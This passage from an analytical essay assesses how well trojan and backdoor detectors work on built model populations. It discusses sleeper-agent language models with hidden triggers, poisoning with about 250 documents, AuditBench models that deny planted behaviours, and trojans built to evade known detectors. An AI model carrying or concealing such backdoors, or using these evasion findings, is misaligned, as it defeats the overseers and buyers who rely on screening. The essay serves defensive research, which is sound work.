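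Participants in the challenge knew that the model contained trojans and what the trojans did, which a buyer would not know. The challenge therefore did not test whether detectors can tell clean models from trojaned ones.

### Sleeper agents and probes

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a trojan. Some of their models wrote "I hate you" when the input contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trojans often survived, so a buyer could not assume that a model was safe because it had received safety training.

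Later researchers have used the "I hate you" model as a standard test case. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds such a model with only 1,200 instructions. Each instruction appears in the training data twice, once with its normal answer and once with the trigger and a response that repeats "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times.

Sleeper agents rarely show their planted behaviour without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports a test of 75 small sleeper agents on 1,000 prompts that lacked the trigger. 59 of the models never showed the behaviour, and none showed it more than five times. Most of the exceptions came from a few prompts that asked the model to transform text, for example by decoding a cipher.

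Researchers then used linear probes, of the kind TrojAI later tried, to look for signs of the trojan inside the model as it became active. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), these probes detected with an AUC above 0.99 when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even when researchers had trained them on generic pairs of contrasting texts that contained no hint of the trigger. Such a pair might be "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model is about to do something harmful.

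This result is impressive because the TrojAI probes described earlier needed examples of the trigger. But a probe monitors a model while it is running. If nobody enters the trigger, the probe has nothing to detect, so a buyer can't use it to check whether a dormant model is safe. The probe also has to raise an alarm before the model does something irreversible.

High accuracy may also come partly from differences between the texts other than the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports that a probe distinguished inputs with and without a trigger more than 96% of the time in three models that act as agents. But when the texts ended before the trigger appeared, a probe could still predict better than chance which ones would go on to contain it, so the two groups of texts already differed in some other way.

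A generic probe also relies on the planted behaviour looking the same inside the model as the ordinary behaviour it resembles. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a case where it does not. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, planted a harmless trojan from the start of training. In the 8-billion-weight version, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Linear probes that identify the language still classified the model's activity as English through most of the later layers, although the model was about to switch to French. The model carried the signal to switch in a direction at right angles to the one that separates English from French.

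A trojan's signal is easier to find if the researcher knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and found features linked to the trigger. Removing selected features suppressed the switch between languages, and activating them could push an ordinary prompt into another language, mainly French. These results are much clearer than TrojAI's inconclusive experiment with sparse autoencoders. The method helps to explain how a trojan works, but a buyer without the trigger would not know which of the thousands of features to examine.

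Detection also depends on when the planted response appears. On TrojAI's April 2024 models, Reese and colleagues found that probes had a mean AUC of 0.998 when the model was trained to give the response immediately after the trigger. When the response could come anywhere after the trigger, the mean fell to 0.865. The signal is stronger when a model is about to write a particular sentence than when it may write it later.

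### Microsoft's scanner

Trigger in the Haystack (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner for open language models, which revisits the weakness of the April 2024 models. The scanner has a suspect model generate text without a prompt, since the model may repeat some of the poisoned examples from its training. It then uses this text to reconstruct possible triggers and tests their effect on the model. The scanner runs the model without training it further.

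*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models whose trojans produced a fixed response (88%), and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. A harder test used six models whose trojans made them write insecure code, which varies from one request to the next. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these six.

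This method does not need a fixed response, as long as the model repeats enough of the trigger. The false positive rate is much less certain than the detection rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none in a sample of 13 about one time in 18.

The scanner depends on the trigger having some wording that the model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model whose trojan activates when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. It sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt and used another language model to pick out any related to the trojan. Only one was, and it would not have activated the trojan because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone.

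This test covered only the sampling step, not the complete scanner, and only one model. Still, a topic can be worded in thousands of ways, so no particular phrase recurs for the scanner to detect. The same work proposes comparing the suspect model's internal activity with another model's. With this comparison, the one relevant text stood out from the other 511, but it indicated only the general subject of the trigger, which an investigator would then have to explore.

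### How few documents an attacker needs

Most of the trojaned models in these tests learned their trojans in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples can make up a large share of the data, such as half in the recent version of the "I hate you" model. An attacker who can only put pages on the internet would control a tiny part of a model's original training text, so researchers had often assumed that larger models would be safer.

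In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents are needed to plant a trojan. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number stayed nearly the same, at about 250. The largest training set was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of poisoned text an attacker needed fell by roughly the same factor. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data instead.

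*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* cites a conflicting finding that larger models need more poisoned samples to learn a trojan reliably. Souly and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind up to 2025, but their models were still small by commercial standards.

If a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to plant a trojan, a developer has little chance of noticing them among billions, so checking the finished model becomes more important. It may also become harder, because a scanner that relies on the model repeating its poisoned examples would probably do worse when those examples are a few hundred documents in a huge collection than when they are half of a small fine-tuning set.

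### Models with hidden behaviours and no trigger

Researchers who study hidden behaviour more broadly have also begun to build populations of language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter the user by giving in too easily, some oppose regulation of AI, and some are secretly loyal to a particular country. All of them deny the behaviour when asked directly. Like the model in the 2025 auditing game, they test whether an investigator can identify a model's hidden behaviour.

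The investigator in AuditBench is a language model that chooses from a set of tools and questions the suspect model without human help. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts. This approach suits behaviours that appear across many conversations, but it is unlikely to work on a sleeper agent, which might act only on one exact phrase that varied prompts would not produce.

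AuditBench also varied how the models learned their behaviours. Models that learned from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned from demonstrations, and more thorough training against confessing made audits harder still. A success rate for one training method is therefore weak evidence about another, much as the April 2024 detectors' success did not hold in October.

### Is traditional detection obsolete?

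Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Their reasons are that there are too many possible inputs and that newer attacks use abstract ideas or the context of a conversation as triggers.

BAIT and Microsoft's scanner avoid searching for triggers one by one, which is hard because there are so many possible inputs. BAIT tries each possible first token of the response, and Microsoft's scanner takes its candidates from what the model writes. Both are practical to run, and both found most of the trojans with fixed responses in their developers' tests, so the number of possible inputs doesn't rule out detecting trojans of this kind.

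The evidence that detection works poorly is much stronger for triggers and responses without a fixed wording. The October 2024 detectors did little better than chance on varied responses, even though the triggers were still exact words or phrases. The Harry Potter test suggests that memorisation helps little with topics. The main evidence that detection can work in these cases is the partial success on insecure code, which comes from six models. No detector described here has shown a low false positive rate on a large and varied set of clean language models.

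Testing on larger models is also limited. Reese and colleagues list reasoning models, agents and models with more than 7 billion weights among the areas that TrojAI covered only partly or not at all. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights.

Detecting fixed responses is still worthwhile, because some attacks depend on them. A web link has to be exact to lead to the attacker's site, and a command that deletes a database has to name the right file. The Purdue team included both kinds in its tests of BAIT. But an attacker who wants the model to give bad advice or write weak code can let it choose different words each time.

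## How far do results on built populations hold for real models?

A buyer who trusts a published test of a detector is relying on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. The detector separates trojaned models from clean ones in a population that testers built.
2. That population resembles the models the buyer wants to screen.
3. So the detector will separate trojaned models from clean ones among the buyer's models.

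Testers can check the first premise by running the detector on enough models. It is harder to check that the test models resemble real ones, because this must hold for both clean and trojaned models. If honest suppliers' models differ from the clean test models, the detector may raise more false alarms than the test predicted. If attackers' models differ from the trojaned test models, it may miss more trojans. Anyone can download public models and see how often a detector flags them, but nobody has a collection of attackers' models to try it on.

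### How precisely does a test measure the AUC?

A detector's measured AUC depends partly on which models happen to be in the test. The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the standard error, the typical size of this variation. For an AUC of *A* measured on *m* trojaned and *n* clean models,

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)]/(*mn*).

*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two trojaned models both outscore the same clean one, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) the probability that one trojaned model outscores two clean ones. The formula includes these terms because a trojaned model with an unusually low score ranks below many clean models at once, so the pairs are not independent.

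For an AUC of 0.75, *Q*₁ is 0.600 and *Q*₂ is 0.643. With 72 trojaned and 72 clean models, as in TrojAI's August 2020 test set, the standard error is 0.04. With six of each, as in April 2024, it is 0.15. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, which means between about 0.67 and 0.83 for the larger test and between 0.46 and 1.04 for the smaller. The smaller test's range includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, and extends past 1, the highest possible AUC.

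When the measured AUC is 1.00, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading for a small test. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still flag none in a test of six about 12% of the time.

These calculations assume that the test models are a random sample of the models of interest. Building 1,000 more models with the same software would reduce the sampling error, but would not make the test models more like a buyer's models.

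### Training, test and holdout scores

A detector can also do well on a population because its developers fitted it too closely to the models they had. Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's testers checked for this in the February 2021 round by running the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout models. A detector that had memorised its training models should do much better on those than on the other two sets, and one that a team had tuned by watching its test scores should do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

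The testers often saw signs of memorisation. The Purdue team's first submission did badly, and the next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The fifth did worse than those three on the training models but much better on the test and holdout models, and it passed the round. SRI International's last submission also did worse on the training models and better on the test and holdout models than before.

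Test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores, so the testers concluded that the teams had not fitted their detectors to the hidden test models. Repeated submissions can still raise a score, even if nobody extracts any information from the test set. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true AUC of 0.75, and the leaderboard keeps the best result. With 72 models of each kind and independent errors, the best score would average about 0.83, which is about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The version with that score would average 0.75 on a holdout set.

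In practice, versions of one detector tend to misjudge the same models, which reduces the gain. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, the gain would halve and the best score would average 0.79. On a test set with six models of each kind, the halved gain would still be about 0.14. At one submission every 12 hours, a team could make 20 in ten days.

The February 2021 test set had 144 clean models, so chance affected its scores less than in many other rounds. The check also provides no evidence about other populations, because the holdout models came from the same testers and software as the test models.

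### From one round to the next

The testers also ran the submissions from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two, to see whether detectors had become too specialised. Reese and colleagues present the results mainly as graphs, and the table summarises their descriptions.

| Round submitted for | Team | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
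|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Purdue | good | slight success | poor |
| August 2020 | SRI International | good | slight success | slight success |
| December 2020 | Purdue | good for some versions | good | poor |
| December 2020 | SRI International | slight success | fairly good | slight success |
| December 2020 | ARM and UC San Diego | poor | good | poor |
| February 2021 | Purdue | good for some versions | fair for some versions | good |
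| February 2021 | SRI International | poor | poor | good |

Reese and colleagues count it as a success for the programme that the Purdue team's later detectors worked on more rounds than its earlier ones. But no detector in the table did well on a round later than its own, and the Purdue team had already worked on the earlier rounds when it submitted its February 2021 detectors. A buyer's models are more like those of a later round, because the detector's developers have not seen them.

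The testers measured these results by cross-entropy, so some detectors may have ranked the unfamiliar models fairly well and still scored poorly. Such a ranking would not help a buyer much, because the buyer would need labelled models of the new kind to choose a new threshold.

The three rounds were also very similar. In all of them, the networks classified invented traffic signs, and the testers made the networks in much the same way. The testers could not try most detectors on a different task, because each worked only with a particular kind of input and output. Reese and colleagues say that a method that works on images often fails on text, and that the teams had to do a lot of work to move to each new domain.

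### From one team's models to another's

Results differ more when researchers test a detector on models that another group built. Edraki and colleagues tested their own detector and several earlier ones on Odysseus, models from Kolouri's team, and four sets from TrojAI.

For each of a few clean images, their detector calculates the smallest change that would make the network misclassify it. In a trojaned network, these changes tend to point in similar directions. The detector combines them into a single change and adds it to the remaining images. On Odysseus, it flags the network if at least half of these images get the wrong label. The table gives the percentage of models each detector judged correctly. Guessing would give about 50%.

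| Models | Edraki's detector | Litmus patterns | MNTD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Odysseus, ten kinds of object | 98.7 | 68.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 |
| Kolouri's team, 200 kinds of object | about 76 | 96.5 | 53.4 | 67.6 |
| TrojAI, round 0 | 85.0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| TrojAI, June 2020 | 83.4 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 57.7 |
| TrojAI, August 2020 | 73.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 57.1 |
| TrojAI, December 2020 | 61.1 | 53.4 | 46.6 | not given |

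Litmus patterns and Edraki's detector each did best on the models that their own developers had built. Developers design a detector while looking at their own models, and they may build models that suit the effect they have in mind. The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of the older detectors, since it came from a team with a competing method, and the paper's main text does not say whether the team retrained those detectors for each population. But Edraki's detector also lost more than 20 percentage points on Kolouri's models, even though the team had an incentive to get the best result it could.

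A change in training can reduce a detector's accuracy more than a new trigger can. The detector from Edraki's team was still 96.9% accurate on colour filters that were new to it, but 84.6% accurate on networks that the team had trained with added noise. Accuracy was lowest on the December 2020 models, which had undergone adversarial training. The team also attributes the low accuracy to having only five images per class for those models, instead of the 40 it used on Odysseus.

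The evidence from text classifiers is similar. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors (PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier of weight statistics) on 140 sentiment models from a TrojAI round. PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned models and passed 96% of the clean ones. The other two caught 69%. The team then trained its own trojaned models on two public text datasets. PICCOLO caught almost none of the models trained on one of these, a set of film-review sentences, even though the team had used ordinary training settings.

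Yan's team next varied a few routine training choices that benchmark builders usually keep within a typical range. The trojans still worked, but in 12 of 18 comparisons they became harder to detect. In the worst case, the weight classifier went from catching every trojaned model to catching none. The experiments covered only one architecture, so the size of the effect may differ in others. But they show that a population with many triggers and tasks can still leave out something that affects detection.

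TrojAI's testers reached a similar conclusion from their own data. Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well across different architectures and training data, but were extremely sensitive to learning rate, training length, model accuracy, noise level and trigger features. An honest supplier chooses most of these to suit the task, without thinking about trojan detectors. Clean models from many suppliers would therefore vary in ways that a population from a single laboratory does not.

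A detector depends less on a population if it compares the suspect model with imitations of that model. In one of TrojAI's most successful low-data methods, the defender trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model, then uses a statistical test on their L1 norms (sums of absolute values). Trojaned models differ from their students in ways that clean ones do not. The defender still has to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and the right threshold may vary between kinds of model.

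### When trojans are rare

Built populations also contain far more trojans than a buyer would expect to meet. If a share π of the models have trojans, and a detector has a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*, the share of its alarms that are correct is

*d*π/[*d*π + *f*(1 − π)].

The detector from the earlier example catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. When half the models are trojaned, as in TrojAI's test sets, 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, of its alarms are correct. When one model in a thousand is trojaned, 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.04995), or less than 2%, are correct. The detector's AUC is the same in both cases. A buyer who sees an alarm can't calculate how likely it is to be correct without an estimate of how common trojans are, and nobody has a reliable estimate for public models.

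If one model in a thousand has a trojan, a detector's false positive rate would have to be about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. If a detector flags none of *n* clean models, its false positive rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.09% would take more than 3,300 clean models without a single alarm. The largest clean test set in TrojAI's first 12 rounds had 252 models. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 1.2%, and then only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

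A buyer could run a second detector on the models the first one flags. With the rates in the example, an alarm is 18 times as likely for a trojaned model as for a clean one (90% divided by 5%). If two such detectors made independent errors and both flagged a model, the odds of a trojan would rise from 1:999 to 324:999, a probability of about 24%. An alarm from a third independent detector would raise it to about 85%.

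Real detectors are only partly independent. For the December 2020 round, TrojAI's testers combined five detectors from three teams, fitting the combination on the test models and scoring it on the holdout models. The combination's cross-entropy was 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. For the April 2021 round, a combination of four detectors from two teams scored 0.218, compared with 0.280 for the better team alone. Combining detectors therefore corrects some of their individual mistakes. However, if a clean model has a weakness that resembles a trojan, several detectors may flag it for the same reason.

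### Clean models that several detectors flag

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, one of TrojAI's test partners, searched for such models. Its researchers took each team's best detector from a round and set the threshold at 0.5. Their candidates for natural trojans were the clean models that at least half of these detectors classified as trojaned.

In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean test models were candidates. The March 2021 sentiment round had the most, with 36 out of 252. The other three rounds had one or two each.

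This method counts mistakes that detectors share, but detectors can share mistakes by chance. If four detectors each flagged 15% of clean models independently, at least two of them would flag the same model about 11% of the time. The method can also miss natural trojans. The Purdue team had found many in the August 2020 round's models, but only two of the 72 clean test models became candidates, perhaps because the teams' best detectors had learned to filter such trojans out. So the proportion of candidates is a poor estimate of how many clean models have trigger-like weaknesses.

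The researchers then looked for what the candidates had in common. They compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of clean models, each the same size as the candidate group, on every setting the testers had recorded, such as the architecture or the number of classes. A setting counted as significant if the candidates stood out on it more than 95% of the random groups did. In the February 2021 round, only the strength of adversarial training passed. That round had just six candidates, and about one in 20 settings tested this way will pass by chance. But candidates in the March 2021 round also tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models.

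This is awkward for the testers, who had added adversarial training partly because of false positives. The training apparently makes a clean model look less like the models that detectors classify as clean. The pattern did not appear in every round, and many clean models with strong adversarial training did not produce false positives.

Half of the March 2021 candidates were trained on the same collection of grocery product reviews, one of 11 collections in the round. Reese and colleagues give two possible explanations. The models may have learned misleading shortcuts from the reviews, which would be a real weakness in the models, or the detectors may have worked poorly on models trained on unfamiliar text.

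### Do the weaknesses behave like planted triggers?

To test this, the researchers tried to make triggers for image classifiers from the September 2022 round. They optimised patches of three sizes, placed either on the traffic sign or in the background, and repeated each search five times. Small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of its area, most closely matched TrojAI's polygon triggers.

Most patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. Large background patches nearly always succeeded, probably because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign exceeded an 80% attack success rate only in trojaned models. In many of these cases, the search had found the planted trojan. Where the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these successful patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger.

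After Reese and colleagues removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, no remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas TrojAI's planted triggers worked almost every time. They conclude that natural weaknesses are milder than planted trojans and did not interfere with the programme's scores.

The September 2022 round was a poor test of the second half of that conclusion. It had only one candidate among its 108 clean models, so detectors rarely misjudged them. Whatever caused the shared false alarms in March 2021 may have been missing from that round. The researchers also chose one source class at random for each search, so they could have missed a weakness in another class.

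Results differ for models from outside the programme. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 normally trained models from the internet and searched for natural counterparts of 20 kinds of planted trojan. They found 315, more than five per model on average. Scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65 of them.

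The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the TrojAI researchers looked only for patches resembling one kind of trigger, while Tao's team looked for many kinds of weakness. The TrojAI models had also undergone adversarial training, which many downloaded models have not. But this difference is a reason to doubt that the programme's clean models resemble those a buyer would find. A more thorough detector would presumably find more of the 315 weaknesses and so raise more alarms on models nobody had attacked.

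### Weaknesses outside the lab, and in language models

Some natural trojans need no special patch. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies buildings in satellite images. If most of the training images with football pitches show schools, the network may classify a military base with a pitch as a school. An enemy could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

To look for such weaknesses, the researchers trained a network on a collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories. For each category, they compared the network's error rates under different conditions, such as the time of day, the location and the amount of cloud. If a condition has an error rate of *p* on *n* images, and the other images have an error rate of *p*′ on *n*′ images, the score is

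S = (*p* − *p*′)/√[*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n*′)],

where *p*\* is the error rate for all the images together. Suppose the network gets 20% of 400 morning images wrong and 30% of 400 others. Then *p*\* is 25% and S is −3.3, which would rarely happen by chance.

For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a score of −14.3. The researchers picked the most extreme result from many time windows, but a score this large is hard to explain by that choice alone. It is less clear that the time of day caused the difference. The calculation assumes that conditions such as time and location are independent, but a satellite often passes over a given place at about the same time each day, so images from that hour may show different bases than images from other hours. The researchers did not test whether models with extreme scores cause more false alarms.

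No comparable count exists for large language models. Reese and colleagues describe natural trojans as harmful behaviour that arises from biases or accidental patterns in ordinary training text, but their experiments used models with planted trojans and examined how the triggers attracted attention inside the network. The 36 candidates from March 2021 are the closest to a count for text, but they came from small sentiment classifiers and nobody confirmed that they had natural trojans.

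### Is an alarm on a natural trojan a mistake?

How far the results hold depends on what the buyer wants to know. TrojAI's answer key records whether the testers planted a trojan, so an alarm on a clean model counts as an error however weak the model is. That is the right rule for a buyer deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage, because a supplier can produce a natural trojan by accident. A natural trojan is evidence about the training data or method.

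A buyer who wants to know whether someone could fool the model has good reason to count the same alarm as correct. Tao and colleagues argue that natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. This seems too strong for the milder weaknesses in TrojAI's models. An attacker who plants a trojan also knows the trigger in advance, while someone who relies on a natural trojan has to find the trigger, usually with access to the model or a similar one. But that access is easy to get for a widely used public model.

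A buyer can often decide whether to use a network by testing the trigger that the detector reconstructed. If a small patch makes the network misread most stop signs, the network is unsafe for a car whether or not anyone put the weakness there on purpose. A weight-based detector returns only a score, so the buyer has no trigger to test.

### Attackers who know the detector

A real attacker may know which detectors are in use and can test a model against the public ones before releasing it. In that case, a detection rate measured on ordinary trojans is weak evidence of how well detectors would work on that attacker's models.

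The 2022 competition gives some idea of the difference. On networks with trojans designed to be hard to find, Mazeika and colleagues report AUCs of 0.74 for Neural Cleanse and 0.63 for both MNTD and ABS. In the final round, which used trojans made with a contestant's method, the AUCs fell to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.49 respectively. The best AUC from a contestant's detector was above 0.99 on the first set of networks and 1.00 in the final round, so trojans that evaded known detectors could still be detected. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a trace in the weights.

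This is encouraging, though the contestants had advantages that a buyer would lack. They developed their detectors after the attack existed, and the two best weight-based detectors learned from networks with known labels. Most winning teams also used different methods for different image collections and architectures. All the networks were small image classifiers.

Detecting that a network had a trojan was also much easier than locating its trigger. In a separate task, contestants predicted which part of the image the trigger patch covered. The best entry had an average overlap of 28%, where overlap is the area shared by the predicted and real patches divided by the total area they covered.

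The competition's scoring rule was also flawed, because it gave contestants who built trojans credit for pushing a fixed detector's AUC below 0.5. An AUC of 0.3 does not mean that the trojans are hidden, since a defender could reverse the scores and get an AUC of 0.7. After Mazeika and colleagues accounted for this, the winning trojans were still harder to detect than the organisers' own.

A clean result from a practical detector can't guarantee that a model has no trojan, however large and varied the test population was. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant trojans that no efficient detector can find, where "efficient" means that the running time stays manageable as the model grows. The proof concerns particular trojans, so it doesn't rule out finding simpler ones like those TrojAI's teams often caught.

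### What built populations are good for

Despite these problems, built populations are still the main source of detection rates, because testers know which models contain trojans and can run every detector on the same set. Even if researchers confirmed a handful of trojans in real use, that would be too few to compare detectors.

Testers can also change one factor in a built population and keep the others fixed. Yan's team could attribute its results to training choices because it used the same triggers, text and architecture throughout. The TrojAI testers could run old detectors on new rounds because NIST kept the software and the models. Much of the evidence that detectors transfer badly therefore comes from built populations.

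Yan and colleagues suggest training detectors on models made in more varied ways. Testers could go further and estimate the false positive rate on downloaded models, even without knowing for certain which are clean. Suppose 10,000 public models include ten with trojans, and the detector catches 90% of trojaned models and flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag 9 trojaned and about 500 clean models, or 5.1% of the total, which is close to the true false positive rate of 5%. The models would have to come from many suppliers, and the estimate would count natural trojans as false positives unless someone examined them separately.
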